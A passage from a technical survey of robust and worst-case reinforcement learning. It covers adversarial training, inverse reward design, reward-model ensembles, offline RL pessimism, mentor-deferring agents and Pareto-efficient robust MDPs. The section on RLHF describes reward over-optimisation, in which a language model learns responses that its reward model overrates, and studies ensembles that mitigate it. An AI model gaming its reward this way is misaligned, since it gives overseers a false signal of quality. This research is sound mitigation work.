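| InvertedPendulum | 1000 | 1000 |
| HalfCheetah | 5093 | 5444 |
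| Swimmer | 358 | 354 |
| Hopper | 3614 | 3590 |
| Walker2d | 5418 | 5854 |

RARL gained 7% on HalfCheetah and 8% on Walker2d, and lost about 1% on Swimmer and Hopper. Averaged over 50 training runs per task, RARL did better on all four of the harder tasks. Its policies also did better under most changes in mass and friction, and against a new adversary trained to attack them, though that adversary used the same kinds of forces as the one in training.

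If RARL has a higher nominal return than ordinary training, ordinary training must have failed to find the best policy for the nominal model, since no policy can have a higher nominal return than that one. Adversarial training can then help by making the search more effective. These gains therefore do not rule out a trade-off between robustness and nominal return.

Tessler and colleagues also found higher returns without disturbances in most of their tasks, and attributed this partly to exploration. Designers usually add random noise to an agent's actions during training so that it tries new things, but the takeover version beat ordinary training even without this noise. The adversary's interventions apparently made the agent explore too.

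Another possible reason is that training against small changes acts as regularisation, which discourages a network from relying on details that happen to work in training. To test this, Tessler and colleagues kept the robust objective but collected the training data without the adversary's interference. The blended version kept most of its gain, which suggests that the objective itself produced it. The takeover version needed both the objective and the interference.

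Neither version helped in every task. In InvertedPendulum, where the agent balances a pole, the takeover version did worse than ordinary training. Tessler and colleagues had chosen its settings on Hopper, and they suspect that those settings may not have suited the new task or that the adversary was too strong.

### The 2026 benchmark

Most researchers tested their methods on disturbances they chose themselves, so their results are hard to compare. Chen and colleagues tested 14 robust methods and 6 standard ones under the same 220 changed conditions, such as stronger gravity or weaker motors. They scored each task on a scale where 0 usually matches a random policy and 100 a good reference policy.

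The robust methods did better on average, but their lead narrowed from 10.3 points under the mildest changes to 5.1 under the most severe. In the locomotion tasks, the changes to gravity, body shape and motor strength ranged from 10% to 40%. Both groups scored lower as the changes grew. All 220 conditions differed from the nominal one, so these averages do not measure how much return the robust methods lose under nominal conditions.

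The lead also partly reflects differences in the underlying algorithms. Two groups of methods that learn by interacting with the environment gained 5.5 and 6.6 points over the algorithms they were built on. One group includes ATLA, and the other includes RARL. Methods that learn from a fixed set of recorded data gained less, and one lost 0.1 points. ATLA also trained for about 5 million steps, compared with 2 million for the ordinary version of its algorithm, so the extra training may account for some of the gain.

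Both groups contain methods without an adversary. One such method, domain randomisation, trains the agent under randomly chosen physical conditions. In a separate set of tests on Hopper, a version of it did best of all the interactive methods under changed dynamics, which RARL is meant to handle. That version uses a different base algorithm from RARL, which tends to do better at locomotion, so the result does not prove that random conditions prepare an agent better than an adversary does. ATLA-SA did best under changed observations, which it was designed to handle, and also under changed actions.

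ATLA-SA was protected against one kind of disturbance but remained vulnerable to others. When Chen and colleagues changed several conditions at once, including mass, motor strength and timing, its score fell below half its nominal level both on Hopper and on a task where a robot arm pushes an object. On Hopper, delays alone reduced the score by about two-thirds, because the one-legged robot falls over when it reacts late.

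### Evidence from robot learning

In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (2021), Lechner and colleagues used theory and a robot-learning experiment to argue that training neural controllers on attacked inputs makes them prone to errors that are brief, systematic or limited to particular situations. A small loss of average accuracy can therefore matter more on a robot than in an image classifier, since one bad steering command may cause a crash.

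A follow-up, *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (2022), tested newer training methods on autonomous driving, mobile robot navigation and gesture recognition. These methods improved the trade-off somewhat, but the loss of ordinary accuracy was still about ten times as large as the gain in robustness. Both studies concern changes to a network's inputs, so they are better evidence about methods like SA-Reg and ATLA than about RARL, whose adversary applies forces.

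More recent tests have used more complex robots, but often only in simulation. Chen and colleagues tested a version of ATLA on a simulated humanoid and a simulated arm that opens a drawer. They found that a high return was a poor indicator of safety. One policy trained with domain randomisation opened the drawer in 99.6% of its attempts, yet exceeded the limit on joint strain in every episode.

### Choosing among several policies

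All the methods so far produce a single policy, which is equally cautious whether or not it is under attack. In *Beyond Worst-case Attacks*, Liu and colleagues (2024) proposed training several policies and letting the agent choose among them after deployment. They keep only non-dominated policies, meaning no other policy does at least as well against every attack and better against some.

| Policy | No attack | Weak attack | Strong attack |
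|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 8 | 7 | 2 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In this hypothetical example, C is better than D in every column, so the designer drops D. The worst-case criterion would keep only C. Liu and colleagues would keep A, B and C, each of which is best in one column. Their training procedure builds such a set by repeatedly searching for a policy that beats all the existing ones against at least one attack.

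Once deployed, the agent picks a policy for each episode and observes the return. It gradually favours the policies that have done well but keeps trying the others in case the attacks change. Suppose nobody attacks for 100 episodes, and the agent uses A 80 times and B and C ten times each. Its total return is 930, compared with 500 if it had used C throughout.

The set of policies has to be small because the agent learns about each one by trying it. Liu and colleagues prove that adapting efficiently is impossible in general if the agent must compete with every policy in a large continuous class. In tests on simulated robots, their method outperformed earlier defences both with and without attacks.

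This only works if the agent survives its mistakes. If a strong attack comes while the agent is using A, the agent gets a return of 0 for that episode and can switch to C for the next. A robot that breaks when it falls has no next episode, so its operator may still prefer to use C from the start.

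## Assuming the worst about unknown rewards and unseen situations

The methods described so far take the reward as given. But a designer may state the wrong reward or forget to mention a danger, and an agent may meet a situation that its data do not cover at all. In this section, a policy's worst-case return is its lowest return over the reward functions or models that the agent cannot rule out.

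### The robot and the lava

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an imaginary engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where possible. She expects only dirt paths and lawns, so she writes a reward function for those. The robot then comes across lava, which Alice never penalised, so a robot that takes her reward literally may drive into it.

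Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the stated reward as evidence of what Alice wants. She presumably chose it because it produced good behaviour in the environment she had in mind, so the robot assumes that

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(b × V)

where V is the expected true return of the behaviour that the stated reward produces in the training environment, and b measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. From this the robot computes a posterior distribution over true rewards. There was no lava in the training environment, so a reward that penalises lava fits the evidence as well as one that ignores it.

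Suppose reaching the target is worth 10 and each dirt square costs 1. The direct route crosses three dirt squares and two of lava, and the detour crosses eight dirt squares. The robot considers three rewards for a lava square, all equally likely:

| Reward per lava square | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 2 |
| 0 (as Alice wrote it) | 7 | 2 |
| −10 | −13 | 2 |
| Average | 2.3 | 2 |
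| Worst case | −13 | 2 |

A robot that maximises the average still crosses the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that planning for the average over the posterior is the same as planning with the mean reward, so the uncertainty has no effect. They instead sample a set W of plausible rewards and choose the trajectory ξ that solves

max over ξ, min over w in W, of w · φ(ξ)

where φ(ξ) lists the features of the trajectory, such as the number of squares of each terrain, and w gives the reward for each feature. This robot takes the detour.

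The robot would also take the detour if the unfamiliar squares were gold worth 3 each, giving up 11 in reward. It avoids the squares because it is unsure about them, and it has no evidence to tell good surprises from bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, using a giant pot of gold as their example.

### Rewards need a reference point

The worst case over rewards has a complication that does not arise with averages. Adding a constant to every return under one candidate reward does not change which action is better under that reward, but it can change which action has the better worst case. Take two actions and two candidate rewards, A and B:

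| | Action 1, reward A | Action 1, reward B | Action 2, reward A | Action 2, reward B | Worst-case choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scale | 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | Action 1 |
| Relative to action 2 | 4 | −1 | 0 | 0 | Action 2 |

In the second row, each number is the return minus what action 2 earns under the same reward. The agent then prefers action 2, because action 1 earns less under reward B. When returns are measured relative to one action in this way, the agent chooses that action unless another earns more under every candidate reward.

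If the designer sets the value of staying still to zero, the robot moves only when moving is better under every reward it considers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues regard this as a desirable default when the robot knows very little. But with enough candidate rewards, almost any movement will look bad under at least one of them, and the robot will stay still.

They compared this reference point with two others. One was the average features of the robot's behaviour in training, which makes it default to what it would have done there. The other adjusted for the total reward available in the environment under each candidate. The training average worked best, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps except for the lava. In a very different environment, familiar behaviour might be impossible or dangerous.

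The robot can also apply rectangularity to rewards by taking the minimum separately at each step instead of once for the whole trajectory. Suppose the route crosses one square of lava and one of ice. One candidate reward function gives −10 for lava and 2 for ice, and the other gives 2 for lava and −10 for ice. The route's return from these squares is −8 under either candidate, but the step-by-step minimum is −20, because it takes the lava reward from the first candidate and the ice reward from the second.

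In the experiments, however, the step-by-step minimum was substantially more reliable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that its extra pessimism made up for having too few samples. To avoid every danger, the step-by-step version needs each dangerous terrain to have a low reward in at least one sample. The whole-trajectory version needs a single sample in which all of them have low rewards, and a small set may not contain one.

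In the main tests, 5% of each map was lava. The robot avoided it reliably when it had a separate indicator for each terrain, and nearly as well when it had only 50 raw sensor features and no indicator for lava. It did much worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target and Alice based her reward on the labels. The labels are not a linear function of the sensor features, so the robot had more trouble finding a linear reward that matched the training behaviour, and it still had to estimate its uncertainty about that reward. The researchers measured only how often the robot touched lava, so a robot that never left its starting square would have had a perfect score. The tests therefore do not show how much return the robot gave up by being cautious.

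*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), a follow-up, describes the goal as choosing actions whose rewards vary little across the posterior. Under this criterion too, the robot treats lava and gold as equally risky until someone tells it which one to avoid. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to the designer to be key.

### Ensembles of reward models

Developers often train language models using reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which annotators compare pairs of responses and a reward model learns to predict which they prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce responses with high predicted rewards. The responses usually improve at first. Later, the predicted reward may keep rising while true quality falls, because the language model has learned to produce responses that the reward model overrates. This is called over-optimisation.

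Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained several reward models and used the lowest score:

R(q, a) = min over i of Rᵢ(q, a)

where q is the prompt, a is the response and Rᵢ is the i-th reward model. If at least one model does not overrate a response, the minimum does not overrate it either. They also tried the mean score, and the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores. A hypothetical example with five reward models and λ = 0.1 shows how the three rules differ:

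| Response | Scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus 0.1 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Flawed, but fools one model | 2, 2, 2, 2, 12 | 4 | 2 | 2.4 |
| Excellent, but one model dislikes it | 6, 6, 6, 6, 1 | 5 | 1 | 4.6 |

The mean ranks the flawed response above the sound one. The minimum ranks those two correctly but puts the excellent response last, so a single model's unduly low score can rule out a good answer. Coste and colleagues note that worst-case optimisation can reduce performance for this reason, although it has the advantage of needing no λ.

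Following an earlier study by Gao and colleagues, they measured true quality cheaply by using a much larger "gold" reward model in place of human raters. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the language model 1.4 billion, and most of the reward models 44 million. In some tests, they reversed a quarter of the preference labels to imitate disagreement between annotators.

One set of tests used best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n responses and returns the one with the highest score. With n up to 12,500, the worst-case rule showed no over-optimisation. Its final gold score was up to about 30% higher than with a single reward model, and up to about 75% higher with noisy labels. Averaging the models' scores also brought large gains, so part of the improvement came from having several models rather than from pessimism. But averaging led to over-optimisation when the labels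 were noisy.

The other tests trained the language model itself by reinforcement learning, and the worst-case rule reduced over-optimisation without eliminating it. Adding a small penalty for moving away from the original language model, with a weight of 0.01, prevented over-optimisation with no notable loss of quality. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as large, which reduced quality significantly. At every penalty weight tested, the worst-case rule did at least as well as the average single model.

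Optimising the worst case therefore raised true quality, as measured by the gold model, whereas many of the robust policies in earlier sections gave up nominal return. Maximising a single model's score was already failing at the ordinary objective, so there was less to lose by being cautious. The set was also small, with five models trained on the same data from the same pretrained model and only random differences between them. That probably kept the caution mild, but it also means the models can share a mistake, such as overrating long answers, that taking the minimum would not correct.

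These language models were small, and it is easier to score well on a gold model than to satisfy people. Ensembles also take more compute to run, and *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) investigates how to measure the uncertainty of a single reward model with less compute.

### Actions missing from the data

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed dataset, so it has to estimate the value of any action that the data do not contain. Some of these estimates will be too high, and an agent that picks the action with the highest estimated value will tend to pick those actions. It cannot discover the errors by trying the actions, as an agent learning online soon would.

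Many offline methods avoid the problem by ignoring actions that are missing from the data. After a recorded step from s to s′ with reward r, they update

Q(s, a) ← r + γ max over a′ recorded in s′ of Q(s′, a′)

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, show that this is worst-case planning in a robust MDP. In their uncertainty set, every recorded state-action pair behaves exactly as it did in the data. An unrecorded pair may give any reward between −R and R, where R is the largest possible reward, and then leads to an extra state that the agent can never leave. The rewards in that state are equally uncertain. The proof has three steps:

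1. The adversary gives the lowest reward, −R, at every step in the extra state, so the value of that state is −R/(1 − γ).
2. An unrecorded action gives −R and then leads to the extra state. Its value is −R − γR/(1 − γ), which also equals −R/(1 − γ).
3. No return can be lower than this, so an unrecorded action can never beat a recorded one. The maximum over all actions is therefore the same as the maximum over recorded actions, which gives the update above.

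With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, every unrecorded action is valued at −100, however harmless it may be. But the uncertainty set allows no doubt about recorded actions, even those tried only once. Suppose the delivery robot's data contain a thousand trips along the main road, with an average return of 7, and a single bridge crossing, with a return of 10. The uncertainty set fixes the bridge's return at 10, so the robot takes the bridge every day. It would never try a new bypass, even one that looks just like the main road.

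Other offline methods subtract a penalty that grows with the agent's uncertainty about an action, a softer kind of pessimism.

### Learning offline without pessimism

Ni and colleagues ask whether offline agents need this pessimism. Their first example has two slot machines, one that pays out half the time and one that never appears in the dataset. A sufficiently pessimistic agent plays the first machine forever. A Bayesian agent maximises its average return over all the models that fit the data and remembers what happens after deployment, so it can try the second machine and then keep to the better one.

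Suppose each agent has 100 plays, and the Bayesian agent tries the second machine ten times before deciding. If that machine pays out 90% of the time, the Bayesian agent can expect about 90 wins against 50 for the pessimistic one. If it pays out 10% of the time, the Bayesian agent can expect about 46. It risks about 4 wins for a chance to gain about 40, which is a good bet as long as no single play can ruin it.

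Their algorithm for larger problems, NEUBAY, trains 100 models of the environment on the dataset. The agent practises in simulated runs, each of which uses one model throughout, and has a memory so it can work out which one. A run stops early if the models' predictions of the next step differ more than they do anywhere in the dataset. NEUBAY does not penalise uncertainty.

The simulated runs have to be long. The value of an action is estimated as the simulated rewards over H steps plus γᴴ times a guess at the value of everything after that, so any overestimate in the guess is also multiplied by γᴴ. With γ = 0.99, about 95% of the error remains after 5 steps but less than 1% after 500. Most pessimistic methods use short runs because simulation errors build up, and they rely on the penalty to control overestimation. NEUBAY's runs often lasted 64 to 512 steps. When Ni and colleagues shortened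 the runs by making the stopping rule stricter, the average score on one benchmark fell from 80.1 to 22.5.

They tested NEUBAY on 33 datasets and compared it with many pessimistic methods. Its average score was 80.1 against 83.6 for the best rival on the D4RL locomotion tasks, and 64.7 against 73.3 on the NeoRL ones. It had the highest average score on 7 datasets, though only 3 of these leads were statistically significant. The results depended on the data:

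| Type of dataset | Number of datasets | NEUBAY among the best methods |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 11 | 5 |
| Medium quality, moderate coverage | 7 | 5 |
| Medium quality, narrow coverage | 15 | 3 |

This fits the slot-machine example. An agent that keeps to poor recorded behaviour will also perform poorly. If the recorded behaviour is decent but covers few situations, the agent has less to gain by departing from it, and its models are less reliable when it does.

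NEUBAY differs from its rivals in many ways besides pessimism. A cleaner test is to add a penalty to NEUBAY and change nothing else. The columns give the weight of the penalty:

| Benchmark | 0 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Adroit (robot hand, 3 tasks) | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
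| AntMaze (4 tasks) | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

On average, adding a penalty to NEUBAY left its score unchanged or lowered it, and large penalties lowered it a lot. A penalty could still help on individual datasets. On one medium-quality Hopper dataset, it raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8, so NEUBAY had reached only about half the achievable return without it. On the maze tasks, NEUBAY averaged 28.8, while the best pessimistic model-based method averaged 64.9. Adding a penalty lowered NEUBAY's score further, so the lack of one does not explain that gap.

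The researchers chose two settings for each dataset by testing in the real environment. This is common practice, and the competing methods also benefited from it, but a designer with only the dataset could not do it. The scores are also averages, so they give little information about rare disasters. Ni and colleagues themselves suggest bringing penalties back where safety is critical.

### An agent that asks for help

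A Bayesian agent explores by trying unfamiliar actions, which is dangerous if a single mistake can be fatal. The agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, by Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter, asks a mentor instead. The mentor may be a person or a policy that the designer trusts.

The agent starts with a countable set of world-models, which may be infinite, and updates their probabilities as it observes the world. It ranks the models by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their total exceeds a parameter β. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case return over the models it has kept. Suppose there are five models, and the agent is choosing between a familiar action and a new one, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

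| Model | Probability | Familiar action | New action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

With β = 0.9 the agent keeps the first three models and takes the new action, whose worst-case return is 0.7. With β = 0.95 it also keeps the fourth and takes the familiar action. The new action's expected return is about 0.82 in both cases.

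To decide whether to ask for help, the agent draws one world-model and one guess at the mentor's policy, each according to its current probability. It then computes the return X that this policy would earn in this world. Let Y be the agent's own best worst-case return and Z a random positive number. The agent lets the mentor decide if X > Y + Z, so it is more likely to ask when the mentor might do much better. It also asks whenever Y = 0, because every action could then be disastrous. Other worst-case agents would freeze or choose arbitrarily in that situation.

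Cohen and Hutter prove three main results:

- In the limit, the agent's own policy earns at least as much as the mentor's.
- The probability of asking for help tends to 0.
- For any event that has never happened, a sufficiently high β makes it very likely that the agent will never be the one to cause it first.

The third result does not require the designer to describe the event. For example, one world-model, M, makes the same predictions as the true model until the agent first drives into a river, and then predicts a reward of 0 forever. Until the agent does so, no evidence can count against M. If β is high enough, M stays among the models that the agent keeps, and driving into the river has a worst-case return of 0. The agent then either does something else or asks the mentor.

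The probability that the agent never causes the event first is at least

1 − (1 − β)/m

where m is the prior probability of M. If m is 0.001, β has to be 0.99999 for a guarantee of 99%. At β = 0.99 the formula gives a negative number, which guarantees nothing. Since the set of models may be infinite, m could be far smaller. A designer who wants a strong guarantee must therefore have the agent take very improbable models seriously, which is a recipe for excessive caution. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the true model, and M with it, gains probability before the agent takes over.

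The argument applies to any event that the models can detect, good or bad, so the agent would stay out of the river but would also not be the first to use a safe new bridge. It can still outdo its mentor in familiar situations. If the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action worth 1 and another worth ½, the agent learns to choose the better one more than half the time.

The proofs assume that the set of models includes the true world, that the agent's set of possible mentors includes the real one, and that the rewards the agent observes always exceed some positive minimum. They do not require the world to be an MDP. The performance results hold only in the limit, and running the agent is infeasible unless the set of models is very simple.

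### What the mentor pays

Deferring to a mentor keeps the agent from freezing, because the mentor acts when the agent does not. It also permanently rules out some pessimistic models. If the mentor drives over the new bridge and the reward stays positive, that refutes the model that predicted a reward of 0 forever, and the agent may cross the bridge itself next time. A pessimistic agent without a mentor might never collect that evidence. But one demonstration may not be enough, because the agent's set of models may also contain one in which only the second crossing is fatal.

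The burden shifts to the mentor, who must answer the agent's requests, and the proofs do not show how many there will be. The total can grow without limit even if the probability of a request tends to 0, as it would if the agent asked with probability 1/t or 1/√t at step t. In the first million steps, the mentor could expect about 14 requests in the first case and about 2,000 in the second. For any given history, raising β can only lower Y, so a designer who wants more safety should expect more requests, at least early on.

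Part of the responsibility for safety also shifts to the mentor. The guarantee covers only events that the agent causes, so it still holds if the mentor is the first to drive into the river. Because the agent asks the mentor when it faces something new, the mentor is likely to get the hardest decisions, sometimes without relevant experience.

Asking the mentor may be worthwhile for a delivery robot. The robot can wait at the kerb while an operator looks at the new bridge, and using a few minutes of the operator's time is better than never using the bridge. But the proofs assume that the mentor can answer at every step, and a helicopter that is losing height cannot wait for an answer.

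## The trade-off between nominal and worst-case return

Deferring to a mentor changes who acts in unfamiliar situations, but the agent still ranks its own policies by worst-case return alone, so it accepts any loss in nominal return for even a slight gain in the worst case. The delivery robot would stay in the depot even if the main road's return on an ordinary day were 7,000 instead of 7.

Xu and Mannor pointed out in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2006) that the worst-case criterion treats the nominal model as just another member of the uncertainty set, although it is the designer's best estimate and may be close to the truth. The resulting policy can be mediocre under every model in the set. They proposed treating nominal and worst-case return as two objectives and computing all the efficient compromises between them.

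In this section, worst-case return usually means the lowest expected return over the models or reward functions in an uncertainty set. For the delivery robot, it means the lowest return over the three kinds of day, unless otherwise stated.

### Ties in the worst case

A designer can sometimes raise the nominal return without lowering the worst-case return, because several policies tie for the highest worst-case return. Grand-Clément gives an example with two candidate models and a discount factor of ½. In model 1, action 1 gives a return of 1 and ends the task, while action 2 wastes a step. In model 2, action 2 gives a return of 4 and ends the task, while action 1 wastes a step.

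| Policy | Return in model 1 | Return in model 2 | Worst-case return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 once, then action 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Action 1 twice, then action 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Action 2 once, then action 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 |

The worst-case criterion ranks the top two policies equally, although the one that tries action 1 twice earns half as much as the other in model 2 and no more in model 1. That policy is not Pareto efficient, because another policy is better in one model and no worse in the other.

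Grand-Clément proves that no policy can beat a worst-case-optimal policy in every model, since it would then have a higher worst-case return. But another policy can match it in some models and beat it in the rest. Among the policies with the best worst-case return, any policy with the highest sum of returns over the models is Pareto efficient.

The policy in the bottom row is also Pareto efficient, and many designers would give up 0.5 in model 1 to gain 2 in model 2. But the worst-case criterion never selects this policy, even with a tie-breaking rule.

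Operations researchers have found the same problem in robust optimisation generally. *Pareto Efficiency in Robust Optimization* reports that Pareto-efficient solutions take little extra computation to find, and tests them on portfolios, inventories and project schedules. *Pareto Adaptive Robust Optimality via a Fourier-Motzkin Elimination Lens* (2020) extends the idea to problems where some decisions can be made after the uncertainty resolves. In its facility-location example, efficient solutions did significantly better outside the worst case.

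### Best-effort policies

*Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to robust MDPs, where the uncertainty set may contain infinitely many models. Its example is a drone flying in uncertain wind. The wind does not respond to the drone's policy, so it makes sense to consider how the drone would perform in milder conditions too.

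A policy is best-effort if it is Pareto efficient across all the models in the uncertainty set. Abate and colleagues look for a policy that is both best-effort and optimal in the worst case, and prove that one always exists if the set is s-rectangular.

In their example, action 1 takes the agent from a start state to a rewarding state with probability ξ, and action 2 does so with probability 2ξ. The agent receives a reward of 1 per step in the rewarding state and leaves it with probability 0.5 at each step. The designer knows only that ξ is between 0 and 0.5. If ξ = 0, neither action reaches the rewarding state, so every policy has a worst-case return of 0. If ξ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, always taking action 2 has an expected return of about 6.2, compared with 4.5 for action 1. Action 2 is better for every ξ above 0, so always taking it is the only best-effort policy.

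Their algorithm narrows down the candidates:

1. Find every policy with the highest worst-case return. If there is only one, stop.
2. Among these, keep the policies with the highest return under the most favourable model. If only one is left, stop.
3. In each state, keep the actions whose value rises fastest as the transition probabilities start to move from the worst case towards the best.
4. If several policies are still left, keep those whose value falls most slowly as the probabilities start to move back from the best case.

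Abate and colleagues tested this in a grid world where the agent tries to reach a goal in as few steps as possible but may slip. For each direction, the agent can choose between an action with a fixed slipping probability p and one whose slipping probability lies between a lower value q and p. Both have the same worst case, but the uncertain action is never worse and may be better.

PRISM, a widely used program for analysing MDPs, tended to keep whichever optimal action came first in the input file. On a grid of 10,000 states, it chose the uncertain action in 21% of states when the fixed action always came first and in 85% when the uncertain action did. With step 2 added, it chose the uncertain action in 100% of states under either ordering. Step 2 increased the running time by about 11% on this grid and roughly doubled it on a grid of 100 states.

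The same rule can break the tie in the earlier lightning example, where a strike destroys the robot wherever it is. Suppose the operator knows every probability except that of lightning, which could be anything from 0 to 1. If lightning is certain, every policy returns −200. At any lower probability, the shortcut has the highest expected return, so it is the only best-effort policy.

If the probability of bridge failure is also uncertain and could be as high as 0.05, the main road is best-effort too, because it does better when the bridge is weak. The algorithm still chooses the shortcut because step 2 uses only the most favourable model. A designer who wants a cautious choice among tied policies would need a different rule.

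Breaking ties cannot raise the nominal return when only one policy has the highest worst-case return, since that policy is already best-effort. There is no tie in the robot example, because the robot's worst-case return is 1 higher in the depot than on the main road. Abate and colleagues suggest extending their method to policies whose worst-case return is within a small ε of the highest. With ε = 1, the main road would qualify, and the operator could choose it for its higher mean return.

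### A weighted sum of the two returns

Xu and Mannor's method allows the agent to give up some worst-case return if the nominal gain is large enough. Let N(π) be the nominal return of policy π and W(π) its worst-case return. The agent maximises

λN(π) + (1 − λ)W(π)

where λ is a weight between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 this is the ordinary objective, and at λ = 0 it is the worst-case criterion.

If λ is strictly between 0 and 1, every policy that maximises the sum is Pareto efficient with respect to N and W. Both weights are positive, so a policy that was better on one measure and no worse on the other would have a higher sum. At λ = 0, a higher nominal return no longer raises the sum, so the maximising policies can again include inefficient ones, which have the same worst-case return as another policy but a lower nominal return.

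Xu and Mannor also prove the converse for uncertain rewards, that every Pareto efficient policy maximises the sum for some λ. This relies on randomisation. If the agent tosses a coin at the start to choose between two policies, its nominal return is the average of theirs, and its worst-case return is at least the average, because the rewards that are worst for one policy may not be worst for the other. The curve of best compromises is therefore concave, so every point on it is optimal for some λ.

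Trying every weight may still not produce the whole curve. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) makes this point about problems with several long-run average costs, where the set of efficient outcomes consists of flat pieces. All points on a flat piece tie at the weight that matches its slope, so an algorithm may return only a corner. The agent has to randomise between corners to reach the points in between.

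### Solving for every weight at once

When only the rewards are uncertain, Xu and Mannor can find the best policies for all weights in a single computation. For discounted returns, they describe a policy by numbers x(s, a), the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action a in state s. These numbers cannot be negative, and for every state s′ they must satisfy

Σ over a of x(s′, a) = p₀(s′) + γ Σ over s and a of P(s′ | s, a) x(s, a)

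The equation balances visits to s′ against the ways of getting there, by starting in it or arriving from another state. The expected return is then the sum of r(s, a)x(s, a) over all states and actions, so the problem becomes

max over x of { λ Σ r⁰(s, a) x(s, a) + (1 − λ) min over r in U of Σ r(s, a) x(s, a) }

where r⁰ is the nominal reward function and U is the set of possible ones. Xu and Mannor assume that U is rectangular and that linear inequalities define the possible rewards in each state. A standard result called linear-programming duality then lets them replace the inner minimum with a maximum over some extra variables. The result is a linear programme, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, for which fast algorithms exist.

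The weight λ appears only in the objective, so the set of permitted solutions is the same for every weight. This set has flat faces and corners, and at least one corner is always optimal. Parametric linear programming moves from corner to corner as λ increases:

1. Set λ = 0 and find a corner with the highest worst-case return. If several tie, take the one with the highest nominal return.
2. Among the directions that raise the nominal return, follow the one that gains most per unit of worst-case return lost, and stop at the next corner.
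3. Repeat step 2 until no direction raises the nominal return.

Each corner is optimal for a range of weights λ, so a finite list of policies covers every weight. The list can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, although Xu and Mannor say the method works well in practice. They give similar methods for tasks of fixed length and for long-run average rewards.

When rewards are uncertain, choosing the weight λ on the nominal return is equivalent to choosing the size of the uncertainty set. Because the return is linear in the rewards, the weighted sum of the nominal and worst-case returns equals the worst-case return over a smaller set, in which every reward function has moved a fraction λ of the way towards the nominal one. For example, if a reward lies between 6 and 14 and its nominal value is 10, a weight of 0.75 has the same effect as planning for the worst value between 9 and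 11.

### The machine-maintenance curve

Xu and Mannor tested their method on a machine that wears out. At each stage the owner can replace it at a known cost or keep it running and risk it deteriorating to the next of n states. The nominal running cost in state h is √(h − 1), and the true cost may differ from this by up to 2h/n in either direction. This uncertainty grows with wear, which gives a cautious owner a reason to replace the machine earlier.

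The labels on their plot give the two ends of the curve:

| Weight on nominal cost | Nominal cost | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | 16.79 | 29.28 |
| λ = 0 | 18.76 | 25.68 |

Moving from the ordinary objective to the worst-case criterion raises the nominal cost by 1.97 (12%) and lowers the worst-case cost by 3.60 (also 12%). On average, the nominal cost rises by 0.55 for each unit reduction in the worst-case cost. Because the trade-off curve is convex, the rise per unit is no more than this average for the first reductions and no less for the last. Optimising for the worst case makes all of these reductions, however much the last ones raise the nominal cost.

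They then simulated each policy 300 times, with running costs drawn uniformly from the permitted ranges. They compared the policies using a generalised mean that weights high costs more heavily as a parameter α increases. Policies with λ close to 1 did well at α = 1, the ordinary mean, but worse at large α. The nominal costs were the true averages in these simulations, so a risk-averse owner can benefit from a lower λ even when the nominal model is right.

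### When the transitions are uncertain

Uncertain transition probabilities make the weighted sum much harder to optimise. Xu and Mannor show this with a small example in which the agent goes from the start to state A or state B with equal probability. From B it always continues to state C. From A it finishes with a reward of 10 under the nominal model, but in the worst case it also goes to C. In C it has two options:

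- the safe action always gives 5;
- the risky action gives 8 under the nominal model and 4 in the worst case.

Suppose λ = 0.5, so the two returns count equally. If the agent reaches C from B, the risky action raises the nominal reward by 3 and lowers the worst-case reward by 1, so the agent should take it. If it reaches C from A, the choice cannot affect the nominal return, because under the nominal model the agent never gets to C that way. Only the worst case matters, so the agent should take the safe action.

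| Action after A | Action after B | Nominal return | Worst-case return | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 7.5 | 5 | 6.25 |
| Risky | Risky | 9 | 4 | 6.5 |
| Safe | Risky | 9 | 4.5 | 6.75 |
| Risky | Safe | 7.5 | 4.5 | 6 |

The best policy takes different actions in the same state, depending on how the agent got there. A policy that ignores the past achieves a weighted sum of at most 6.5, even if it randomises in C. The agent needs memory only when λ is between 0 and 1, because it can always choose the safe action at λ = 0 and the risky one at λ = 1.

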